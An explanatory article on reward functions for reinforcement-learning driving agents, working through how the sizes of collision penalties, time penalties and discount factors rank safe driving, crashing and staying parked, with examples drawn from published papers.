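# Reward functions for autonomous driving: collision penalties, risk and human driver behaviour

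## How a driving agent learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a rule written by its designers (the reward function) scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In autonomous driving, the agent controls a car, usually a simulated one. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms that researchers include in these reward functions into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and points out that they partly conflict. For example, a car is safest when it stands still, but then it makes no progress. Designers settle such conflicts by weighting the terms, which is easy to do badly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined reward functions from 19 publications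 and found flaws in most of them.

### A left turn in numbers

When a car waits at an intersection to turn left across oncoming traffic, the state is everything in the scene that affects what happens next, including each vehicle's position and speed and the colour of the light. The agent usually observes only part of the state and can't see the oncoming driver's intentions. An action is what the car does for one time step, often a tenth of a second. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), an action combines one of seven accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s² with one of thirteen steering angles. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to a probability for each action, such as 90% for staying at the line and 10% for pulling out.

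After each step, the reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the agent a number that depends on the state, the action and the next state. The sum of these numbers over one drive is the return, G. Since the same policy π meets different traffic on different days, training aims to maximize the average return, J(π) = E[G], called the expected return.

Suppose the designers give the agent 10 points for reaching the road on the left, subtract 0.2 for every second until then, and subtract 20 for a collision. The drive also ends if there is a collision or after 60 seconds. The first column of numbers shows the returns of three possible drives under these weights, and each of the other columns shows their returns with one weight changed.

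| Drive | Original weights | Collision costs 5 | Time costs 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for a gap, completes the turn at 20 s | 6.0 | 6.0 | −30.0 |
| Never leaves the line | −12.0 | −12.0 | −120.0 |
| Pulls out at once, crashes at 3 s | −20.6 | −5.6 | −26.0 |

The original weights rank the three drives as most people would. With a smaller collision penalty, crashing scores higher than waiting, although the safe turn still scores highest. With a larger time penalty, crashing scores highest, because it incurs that penalty for only three seconds, compared with twenty for the safe turn. The collision penalty in that last column is unchanged from the original. Its size means little without the other weights. Abouelazm and colleagues retell a case from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road and the penalty for lost progress keeps growing, until driving into the obstacle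 is penalised less than waiting behind it.

Even the original weights are less sensible than they look. Let a bolder policy pull out into short gaps, so that it finishes in 5 seconds nineteen times out of twenty and crashes the twentieth time. Its expected return is 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 20.6 = 7.5, which beats the 6.0 of the patient turn. The bold policy stays ahead until it crashes in about one turn in ten. (For driving against staying parked, the break-even collision rate is the reward function's indifference point.)

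### What discounting does

Most training algorithms give future rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 s, a reward ten seconds ahead is 100 steps away and is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A collision penalty of 20 at that distance therefore counts as about 7.3.

With this discounting and the original weights, the left turn scores about −0.4 if the agent turns safely, −2.0 if it waits and −15.3 if it crashes. The order stays the same, but the safe turn's lead over waiting falls from 18 points to 1.6, mostly because the arrival reward, twenty seconds away, shrinks from 10 to 1.3. Discounting therefore lowers the crash rate above which a beginner should wait rather than try the turn, from about two attempts in three to about one in nine.

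How much a discount factor γ shrinks a future reward depends on the length of the time step. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in their simulator GIGAFLOW with γ = 0.999 and steps of 0.3 s, so a reward ten seconds ahead keeps 97% of its size. Discounting still gives an agent at a red light a reason to drive through, because it would reach its goal reward sooner. They call this the "impatient nature" of discounting. At their settings, a ten-second wait reduces a goal reward of 1 by about 0.03, but a five-minute wait would reduce it by 0.63, which is more than many of the red-light penalties they used. To work around this, they capped red lights in training at ten seconds.

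Knox and colleagues do not treat discounting as part of the task's definition. Nearly all the papers they reviewed discount future rewards to aid learning. But when they work out which drive a reward function scores higher, they add up the rewards without discounting, as is usual for tasks that have an end.

### How training runs

Learning to drive by reinforcement takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads, so it happens in simulators. Many copies of a simulated world run in parallel, and the policy drives in all of them. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each state. A policy-gradient method then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. This cycle repeats throughout training. Rewards for arriving are rare, so many designers add reward shaping,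 which is extra reward for behaviour they think leads to good outcomes.

The most common policy-gradient method in this field is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO limits how far one round of updates moves the policy. Once the probability of a successful action has grown by a set fraction, typically 20%, raising it further does not improve the training objective in that round. If pulling out had a probability of 10% and went well, for example, there would be no benefit in raising that probability past 12%. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. One task with a very low score pulled down the second average.

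The full GIGAFLOW run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The policy learned almost nothing from most of this driving, because driving straight between intersections matches the critic's predictions, so the training program discarded about 80% of the samples. At a test junction without traffic lights, the policy at first managed only the right turn, then learned unprotected left turns and U-turns, and did all of them reliably after about a trillion steps.

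Behavioural cloning needs no reward. It trains the policy to give a high probability to whatever a human driver did, by minimising −log π(a | o) over recorded pairs of observation o and action a. A cloned policy therefore pulls out where the recorded drivers pulled out. The formula does not include collisions, so it penalises a copying error in a tight gap no more than the same error on an empty road. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that imitation typically needs large amounts of human data because small errors carry the car into situations that the recordings do not cover.

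Training in a simulator, unlike cloning, requires a way to control the other cars. In self-play, copies of the policy drive them, so the traffic improves along with the policy and no human data is necessary. The reward can be very simple. Cornelisse and colleagues use +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. But driving depends on shared conventions, unlike chess, where the whole aim is to beat the opponent, and copies of one policy can settle on conventions that no human follows. For example, they might learn that the turning car always goes first. *SPACeR*, a 2025 paper on self-play with a human-trained reference model, treats this divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using such policies on real roads.

 

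A driving policy can also get good results without self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy trained as the only learner in its traffic with self-play versions trained alongside up to ten copies of themselves and a few rule-based cars. They performed about equally well on average, although the self-play versions had trained for twice as many updates.

### Simulators, datasets and the other cars

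A handful of simulators and datasets recur throughout the research on driving rewards.

- CARLA is a photorealistic simulator, detailed but slow, whose test routes of 1–3 km contain hand-designed hazards such as a pedestrian who darts into the road.
- nuPlan combines human driving recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a simulator and a score.
- NAVSIM tests planned trajectories over four seconds on scenes from the nuPlan recordings, while the other road users carry on regardless of what the tested car does.
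- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds about 500,000 training scenarios of roughly nine seconds each, recorded in several US cities.
- Waymax is a simulator that runs the Waymo scenarios.
- PufferDrive is a fast simulator that reduces traffic to boxes and lines and comes with its own PPO training loop; Cornelisse and colleagues ran some 63 years of driving in it within 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

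Cars that aren't driven by a copy of the policy either replay a recording or follow a formula. Replayed cars cannot react to the agent. If the agent turns left in front of one, the car keeps going even if the real driver would have braked. A replayed car may also hit the agent from behind. Benchmarks therefore often count only at-fault collisions, which are those their rules attribute to the tested vehicle.

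The usual formula is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration to

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the driver's desired gap. s* consists of a standstill distance s₀, a time headway T, and a term that grows with the closing speed Δv. The maximum acceleration is a, and b is a comfortable rate of braking. On an empty road the car speeds up towards v₀, and it brakes as s falls below s*. The formula describes a single lane and includes only the vehicle in front, so it has no term for a driver who slows down to let someone turn. Simulators add the steering, which does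 not always work well. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute 55.6% of their policy's 187 collisions in Waymax to unavoidable behaviour by IDM cars, such as swerving into the tested vehicle.

### Reward, cost, score and what people want

Knox and colleagues explain that return in reinforcement learning, cost in motion planning and utility in economics are nearly the same quantity, except that cost has the opposite sign. But these quantities serve different purposes. A training reward shapes the policy and is no longer needed once training ends. A planner uses its cost function while driving. It generates several trajectories, computes the cost of each and follows the one with the lowest cost. A benchmark score is used to evaluate the driving afterwards.

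One formula can do two of these jobs. The score in *NAVSIM* (2024) comes from a rule-based planner that used it to choose among its own proposals:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC drops to 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, and DAC does so when the car leaves the drivable area. EP is progress relative to what a safe planner could achieve, C is comfort, and TTC is 1 unless the time to collision falls below a threshold. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their speed and direction. In the left turn, a safe and comfortable drive with full progress scores 1 and an at-fault crash scores 0. A car that stays at the line while the reference planner finds a way to go scores 7/12, or 0.58. Because the test lasts four seconds, a patient driver and a car that will never move can get the same score. *Do Better Visual Representations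 Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) lists the parts of the successor score, EPDMS, which adds driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and a second measure of comfort.

A policy can satisfy its training reward and still fail a benchmark that defines violations differently. Sisask and colleagues penalised their agents for touching a stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation when the light changes before the car has fully entered the intersection, and they estimate that this mismatch explains around 84% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Benchmarks also differ in how they score the same violation. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, according to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, while nuPlan's score does not include it.

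None of these numbers is the same as what passengers, other road users or regulators want. Human drivers score 91% on the recordings behind NAVSIM. They score 95% on the benchmark itself, but only after its makers removed trivial scenes and every scene in which the human scored below 80%, partly to get rid of faulty annotations.

### Where the human driver comes in

The agent has to predict whether the oncoming driver will brake, because the safety of the turn depends on it. Recordings of people making the same turn can also supply the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from recorded behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is roughly optimal for that function. If drivers regularly let four-second gaps pass and take six-second ones, the inferred weights must give turning into a four-second gap a lower expected reward than waiting.

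Designers can instead write the reward themselves and keep the agent close to human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues first train a policy to imitate a small amount of human driving. They then train the agent by self-play with a KL penalty, which grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of the imitation policy. The reward still defines where the agent should go and what it should avoid, and the penalty encourages it to do both in a more human way.

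Finally, human driving can serve as the standard for evaluating simulated drivers. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores simulated traffic by how probable the simulation makes the recorded behaviour of real road users. This measures realism, which can conflict with safety. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that a perfect score on the challenge's collision measure would require simulated cars to crash wherever the recorded ones did, whereas their own training reward penalises crashes.

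## How large a collision penalty must be

Whether a collision penalty deters risky driving depends on how much reward the car can gain by taking the risk. Knox and colleagues judged published penalties on this basis in a survey that appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They gathered every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus a few from driving venues, for a total of 19. They chose ten for close study and wrote to their authors, because only one of the ten fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive.

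Eight of the teams explained how they chose their weights, and all eight adjusted them by hand until the trained agent drove acceptably. Hand tuning exposes weights that make the car freeze or drive in circles, but it reveals little about crashes too rare to occur in a test run.

### A certain crash or a parked car

The simplest check in the survey compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Hardly anyone would choose the crash, so a sound reward function should give the drive that crashes a lower return than staying parked.

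The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA trained an agent with this reward at each step:

R = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo.

Here Δd is the progress along the route in metres and Δv the change in speed in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in the share of the car that is on the pavement and in the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues assume a route of 1 km, a speed of 60 km/h and a crash that wrecks the car in the opposite lane. Without discounting, the returns are:

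- Crash halfway: 500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 − 2 = 501
- Stay parked: 0
- Arrive: 1,000 + 0.05 × 60 = 1,003

The crash scores 501 points more than the parked car. It loses 2 points, almost all of them for entering the opposite lane. If the car hit something in its own lane, it would lose 0.00002 points, which it would earn back with 0.02 mm of progress.

This comparison is possible for nine of the ten reward functions. In the tenth paper's task, collisions appear to be impossible. Seven of the nine give the crash the higher return.

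| Task | Penalty for hitting a vehicle | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game (2018) | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Town driving from camera images (2018) | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway overtaking (2019) | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a computed target speed (2020) | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
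| CARLA paper (2017) | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner (2020) | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |

The racing game is a separate case, since nobody expects road safety from it. In the other tasks, the collision penalties look small next to the points the car gains or loses the rest of the time. The camera-based agent of 2018 receives its speed in km/h as a reward ten times a second, so at 60 km/h it earns back the 100 points for a collision in two steps. The agent with the separate planner instead loses about 10 points net for every second at a standstill, mostly for missing its target speed, so it loses as many points in five seconds of waiting as in a collision.

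Knox and colleagues had to guess several route lengths, but the ranking hardly depends on them. In all seven tasks, at the speeds they assume, three seconds of good driving followed by a crash scores higher than staying parked. They did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside their close study, but they judged that a similar proportion would fail.

### From a ranking to a crash rate

Ranking a certain crash below a parked car is a low bar, because real driving decisions involve small risks. For the two reward functions that passed, Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. They look for the probability of arrival p that makes driving and parking equally good:

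G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

At that probability there are p/(1 − p) successful drives for every crash. Since the crash happens halfway along the route, the distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times its length. This is the reward function's indifference point in kilometres per collision.

The stricter of the two comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. Its reward function subtracts 0.1 for every 0.1 s step, another 0.1 for every step in which the car accelerates or brakes, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at speed v in m/s. On a route of about 40 m, its best policy took an average of 29.6 s and changed speed an average of 18.2 times, so its average speed was 1.35 m/s. A car that stays parked reaches the time limit after 120 s.

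- Arrive: −29.6 − 1.82 = −31.4
- Stay parked: −120
- Crash halfway: −14.8 − 0.91 − 1,000 × (1.35² + 0.5) ≈ −2,342

Solving for p gives (2,342 − 120) / (2,342 − 31.4) = 0.9617, or about 25 successful drives per collision. This equals one collision every 1.02 km.

The published calculation gives −515.71 for the crash, which is the return for a crash at zero speed. With that figure, p would be 0.817 and the distance 0.2 km. The stated reward and the final p both require about −2,342, so the error is in an intermediate line and does not change the result.

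The result depends on how long the parked car has to wait. With a time limit of 60 s, parking would lose only 60 points and the indifference point would move to 3.2 km. The other reward function that passed, from a 2018 paper on intersections with blocked views, gives 1 for crossing and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each 0.2 s step. Its indifference point is 0.11 km.

To approximate a drunk teenager's collision rate, Knox and colleagues multiplied the rate of police-reported collisions among US drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of how much drinking beyond the legal limit raises the risk. Under all nine reward functions, a policy that crashes more often than this still scores higher by driving than by staying parked. Under LeTS-Drive's, the strictest of the nine, that holds even for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often. The comparison is rough, because a kilometre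 of crowded junctions contains more hazards than an average kilometre of road, and police reports omit many minor collisions that a simulator would count. But these differences would together have to amount to a factor of 2,000 to explain the gap for even the strictest reward function.

### The penalty that a human crash rate requires

The calculation also works in reverse, from a tolerable crash rate to a penalty. Suppose a car earns r points per kilometre and nothing while parked, and the designers add up its rewards without discounting. A policy that averages N km between collisions earns rN points for every penalty C that it pays. Driving and parking are equally good when rN − C = 0, so

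C = rN.

The penalty must equal the reward that the car earns over the distance between two tolerable collisions. If the car earns one point per metre and one collision per kilometre is tolerable, the penalty must be 1,000 points. The factor of 2,000 implies that the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km per collision, which requires a penalty of 2 million points. A sober teenager's risk is 37 times lower, which gives about 75,000 km per collision and a penalty of 75 million points. If an average adult has one police-reported collision per 500,000 km, the penalty rises to 500 million points.

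When the reward function also penalizes parking, r is the reward for driving minus the reward for parking. In LeTS-Drive, r is 89 points per 40 m route. To match the drunk teenager's collision rate, the policy would have to complete about 50,000 routes per collision, which would require a penalty of about 4.4 million points. The actual penalty is about 2,300 points at the policy's average speed.

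Rewards published since the survey are no stricter. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for success and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these terminal rewards, a policy that hits another vehicle on seven drives in ten, or a pedestrian on six in ten, still scores higher by driving than by parking. The agent also earns points for speed and progress, which favours driving even more.

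*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) awards 100 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 50 for a collision. On those terms alone, a car that crashes in two out of three drives breaks even. The reward function also subtracts the square of the distance to the destination at every step. If that distance is in metres, a car 10 m from its goal loses 100 points per step, twice the collision penalty.

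Whether a penalty makes crashing worse than staying parked also depends on whether the car can keep driving afterwards. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision, but lets the car continue. A car that collides once and still reaches the goal scores 0.25, more than the 0 for staying parked, while a car that collides once and gets no further scores -0.75.

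Even a large collision penalty can be too small, depending on the rest of the reward. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a collision reward of about −3,000. At each step without a collision, the car receives a constant minus terms that grow as its gaps to nearby vehicles shrink. There is no separate term for distance covered, so this reward largely avoids the trade-off between progress and safety that makes the other penalties too small. In a reward that gave one point per metre, 3 km of driving would offset the same −3,000.

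### Why a very large penalty can stall training

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argued that training would break down if designers set the penalty to 500 million. Their example is a car that learns to overtake.

1. Training maximises the expected return. Let a drive that ends in an accident have a return of −r and every other drive a return between −1 and 1, depending on how well the overtaking went.
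2. Accidents with probability p lower the expected return by pr. If pr is negligible, a reckless policy that completes more overtaking manoeuvres can score higher than a careful one.
3. To keep the accident probability at or below p, r must therefore be much larger than 1/p. For a probability of one in a billion, r must be far above a billion.
4. The variance of the return is then about pr². With r = 1/p this is 1/p, and if r is ten times larger, the variance is a hundred times larger.
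5. When sampled returns vary this much, a policy-gradient method's estimates of how to change the policy become too noisy to learn from.

For example, suppose p is 1 in 1,000 and r is 10,000. The variance is then about 100,000, so estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 would take about ten million drives, compared with at most a hundred if there were no accidents.

Subtracting a baseline, such as the critic's prediction, from each return usually reduces the noise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline estimate would be just as unstable. They add that an accident with probability p occurs on average once in 1/p drives, so any method that learns from expected returns needs at least 1/p samples.

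The variance calculation is correct, but the claim that r must be much larger than 1/p is weaker, because it assumes that the agent must give up a substantial part of its return to avoid the accident. Suppose that slowing down before a blind corner reduces the return by 0.01 points and lowers the probability of an accident by 1 in 10,000. Any penalty above 100 then makes slowing down worthwhile. The penalty would need to exceed 10 million only if slowing down lowered the probability by just one in a billion. The necessary penalty therefore depends on how much return the agent loses for a given reduction in risk, and this loss is often small.

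The same point limits what we can predict from an indifference point. Sisask and colleagues penalise a collision by C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in m/s and C is at most 1. At 50 km/h, the largest penalty is 2.4 points. The car earns 0.25 for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart, so 48 seconds of driving, or some 660 m, earns enough to offset that penalty. This is more lenient than the penalty in LeTS-Drive. Yet most of the reward terms follow GIGAFLOW, and Sisask and colleagues report that GIGAFLOW's policy drove more than 3 million simulated km between incidents of colliding or leaving the road. That figure comes from self-play, where the traffic is easier to predict than human drivers, but it suggests that a policy can become far safer than its reward function requires, provided that driving safely slows progress only a little.

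When driving safely means making slower progress, a small collision penalty can leave risky manoeuvres worthwhile. One policy that Sisask and colleagues tested in CARLA collided with other vehicles 15 times, including three times in the oncoming lane while overtaking. Those three collisions may have been errors of judgement rather than calculated risks, but the reward weights do determine how much risk is worth taking to overtake.

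The lower limit of 1/p samples has also become easier to meet since 2016. Over the 1.6 billion km of GIGAFLOW's training, a policy with one collision per 500,000 km would have about 3,200 collisions, enough to learn something from. The limit is still very hard to meet when the accident probability is one in a billion manoeuvres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that safety should come from rules outside the learned policy. In their design, the policy chooses a target speed, a position in the lane, and which cars to let through, go ahead of or keep away from. A planner without learned components turns these choices into a path, rejecting any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted path at about the same time. Because the accident penalty is no longer the only safeguard against collisions, it doesn't need to be enormous.

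They describe this as guaranteeing safety, but the guarantee depends on the predictions being accurate. If an oncoming driver speeds up unexpectedly, the planner may have approved a path that leads to a crash. Their only test was a demonstration with proprietary software, in which cars merging from both sides had to cross into each other's lanes. They left a reproducible comparison with other methods to future work.

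### The car that never moves

A huge penalty can also teach the agent to stay where it is, which Knox and colleagues discuss as an objection to their own test. Early in training the agent crashes often, so it correctly learns that driving brings less reward than staying still. It then stops trying and never becomes good enough for driving to bring more.

Suppose arriving earns A, a crash costs C, parking earns nothing and the agent crashes in a share q of its attempts. Trying beats parking only as long as

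C < A(1 − q)/q.

An agent that crashes in half its attempts will keep trying only if the penalty is smaller than the arrival reward. The limit rises to 9 times the arrival reward at a crash rate of 10%, 99 times at 1%, and 999 times at 0.1%.

Knox and colleagues propose starting training with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Because training ends with the true reward function, the smaller early penalties do not change which policy is best. They did not test the proposal, and they call for experiments to show that agents can learn under reward functions that pass their checks. Gradual increases address the problem of the parked car, but the variance problem remains at the end of training, when the penalty is at full size and collisions are rare. Each increase also changes the returns that the critic has learned to predict, so raising the penalty quickly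 could disturb training.

Designers can also address this problem by starting with a better policy, which lowers the crash rate q before the penalty takes effect. For this demonstration, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first trained their policy to imitate human drivers. If such a policy crashes in 1% of its attempts, designers can set the penalty to 50 times the arrival reward from the start of training without making parking the better option.

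A planner can also supply the examples. For automated parking, *REAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to imitate a rule-based planner wherever the planner could find a path. The probability of using the planner's actions fell from 1 to 0 over the first 8,000 rounds of training, as reinforcement learning took over. The method also stored the rare collision-free successes separately so that training could revisit them. In simulated tests on 200 pairs of starting points and targets for each type of space, the final policy collided in 11.5% of attempts at ordinary spaces and 28.5% of attempts at mechanical ones, which leave about 10 cm on either side of the car. Imitating a planner early in training evidently makes learning possible, but it does not make collisions rare, at least in spaces this tight.

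### Setting a crash rate instead of a penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning spares designers the choice of a penalty. They state how many collisions per drive they will tolerate, and training finds the penalty. If K is the number of collisions in a drive and d the limit, the task is to maximise E[G] subject to E[K] ≤ d. Here G contains rewards for progress and comfort but no collision term. A standard way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that turns the limit into a price:

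L(π, λ) = E[G] − λ(E[K] − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy π as if each collision cost λ points, and then it adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[K] − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With a limit of 1 collision in 1,000 drives and η = 100, a policy that collides in 5% of its drives raises the price by 4.9 points per update. When the rate reaches the limit, λ stops moving. If collisions disappear altogether, λ falls by 0.1 per update.

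In effect, this raises the penalty during training, and the measured collision rate determines how fast. The size of λ also comes to depend on how much progress the car must give up to avoid collisions. If it must give up very little, a modest λ is enough, and there is no need to guess a value such as 500 million.

Rare events are still a problem for this method. Suppose the limit is one collision in a million drives and each update uses 10,000 drives. Most updates then contain no collision, and λ falls by η/1,000,000 each time. When a collision occurs, λ rises by about η/10,000, a hundred times as much, although the policy may not have changed. Averaging over more drives steadies λ but takes longer. Measuring the collision rate to within about 10% takes around a hundred collisions, or a hundred million drives at this limit.

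A parked car also satisfies every limit on collisions. If the policy cannot yet meet the limit while driving, λ keeps rising until standing still scores highest, as it would under a huge fixed penalty. Designers can start with a looser limit and tighten it, much as they would raise a fixed penalty.

The limit applies to the average over all drives, so the policy could drive badly at a few difficult junctions and still meet the limit by driving very safely on most roads. The planner of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues checks each path individually. They also rejected an earlier kind of constrained learning because it required safety to be a linear function of the policy's parameters, and a neural network's parameters affect safety in a highly non-linear way. A Lagrange multiplier does not need that assumption, since it uses only the measured rate.

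### Ending the drive as a penalty

Many simulators end the drive at a collision, and the car loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. With a discount factor γ and a steady reward of x per step, that loss is

x(1 + γ + γ² + …) = x/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the car loses 100 steps of reward, or ten seconds' worth if each step lasts 0.1 s. At 50 km/h and one point per metre, this comes to about 139 points. With GIGAFLOW's discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 s, the car loses 1,000 steps of reward, or five minutes' worth. At the same speed and reward per metre, this comes to about 4,200 points, which is a real deterrent but equals the reward for only about 4 km of driving.

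The CARLA reward of 2017 shows the limits of relying on the loss of future rewards. A car that crashes halfway loses the roughly 500 points it would have earned on the rest of its route, plus just 2 points in penalties, so it scores much lower than a car that arrives. But it keeps the 500 points from the first half. When driving earns points and parking earns none, only an explicit penalty can make a crash score lower than staying parked.

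When the remaining steps would bring negative rewards, ending the drive benefits the agent, as in the left-turn example with the larger time penalty. A designer who relies on ending the drive to deter collisions therefore has to check that an agent in trouble, such as one stuck behind an obstacle, still has a positive expected reward from continuing.

Sisask and colleagues combine both kinds of deterrent. They draw each agent's collision coefficient C at random between 0 and 1, and a collision ends the drive only for agents with a coefficient of at least 0.5. An agent with C = 0.2 loses 0.4 points in a collision at 10 m/s, which it can recover with two more waypoints. An agent with C = 0.5 loses 1 point and all later rewards in the same collision. Their reason for ending the drive is that a crashed car in the real world doesn't go on collecting rewards.

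Training episodes in their simulator last only 20 to 40 seconds. When an episode reaches the time limit, they add to its return the critic's estimate of the reward the car would have earned by driving on. Without this addition, a crash in the last second would forfeit almost no reward.

### Penalties that grow with impact speed

A flat penalty is the same for a scrape in a car park as for a crash at 100 km/h, so it gives the agent no reason to brake once a collision has become unavoidable. If the reward function also penalises harsh braking, the agent scores higher by not braking.

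The strongest comfort penalty that Sisask and colleagues use deducts 0.01 points for each 0.1 s step in which the agent accelerates or brakes at more than 3 m/s². An agent that brakes at 4 m/s² for one second before an unavoidable crash therefore loses 0.1 points, but its impact speed v falls by 4 m/s, which reduces the collision penalty, C(1 + 0.1v), by 0.4C. Such braking raises the total reward by 0.3 points if C = 1 but lowers it if C is below 0.25. If the collision penalty is the same at every speed, such braking always lowers the reward.

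How strongly the penalty should grow with speed is a separate choice. The formulas of Sisask and colleagues and of LeTS-Drive give very different penalties relative to a collision at zero speed.

| Car's speed at impact | Flat penalty | C(1 + 0.1v) | 1,000(v² + 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 1 | 1.5 | 51 |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1 | 2 | 201 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1 | 3 | 801 |

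The energy of a moving car grows with the square of its speed, which supports the LeTS-Drive formula if the penalty is meant to reflect the physical severity of the crash. But a steep formula penalises slow collisions comparatively lightly, and it increases the variance that worried Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, because a few fast crashes dominate the average. The indifference point also varies with impact speed. With the other LeTS-Drive figures unchanged, it rises from 1.02 km per collision at 1.35 m/s to about 45 km at 10 m/s.

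Both formulas use the car's own speed, which can be a poor measure of how severe an impact is. A car at 20 m/s that touches another doing 18 m/s receives three times the standstill penalty under the first formula, although their relative speed is only 2 m/s. A stationary car hit by another at 20 m/s receives the minimum penalty. *How to Brake?* (2025), a paper on emergency braking with vehicles ahead and behind, instead makes the penalty proportional to the relative speed and gives a constant reward for a drive without a collision. Scaling the penalty this way matters when the car has to choose between collisions. Hard braking may avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but cause a collision from behind, and a flat penalty would be the same for a hard impact as for a light one.

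Some reward functions also vary the penalty by what the car hits. The camera-based agent of 2018 loses 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for a tree or a pole. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* subtracts 15 for a pedestrian and 10 for a vehicle at any speed, so a gentle bump into a pedestrian is penalised more than a head-on crash with a car.

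Every impact in parking is slow, so speed is a poor guide to severity. Li and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty ignores differences between collisions that the agent could learn from, so they scale the penalty by the share of the planned path that lies in collision. A path with 80% of its length inside a wall gets a larger penalty than one with 20% inside, and the agent can tell that it is getting closer to a safe path before it finds one. Their planner collided in 11.5% of attempts at ordinary spaces, compared with 22% for a planner that used the same basic algorithm and perception system but none of their other changes. The graded penalty may account for part of that difference, along with the new network design and an extra reward for keeping clear of obstacles.

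## Rewarding progress, lane keeping and comfort

A simulated car drives nearly all of the time without a collision, so most of its rewards depend on progress, speed, lane position, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. Designers usually write a term for each of these and add the terms up. The terms work well on ordinary stretches of road, but each can give the worse driver a higher score in some situation.

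### Progress and speed

The least ambiguous progress reward is a payment for arriving, but an agent that can't drive yet hardly ever receives it. Most designers therefore pay at every step for the distance covered or for the current speed. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car driving away from its destination can then earn as much as one driving towards it. A reward for getting closer in a straight line has a different fault, because a driver who has to go round a lake would lose points for taking the only road. They recommend measuring progress along the route:

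r_progress = ℓ(t − 1) − ℓ(t),

where ℓ(t) is the road distance that remains at step t.

Some designers instead set a target speed and penalise deviations from it. The target is often just the speed limit, whatever the traffic or weather. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, describe a more careful version, which they wrote when they rebuilt a 2024 driving agent called Think2Drive:

r_speed = 1 − |v − v_target| / 7.5,

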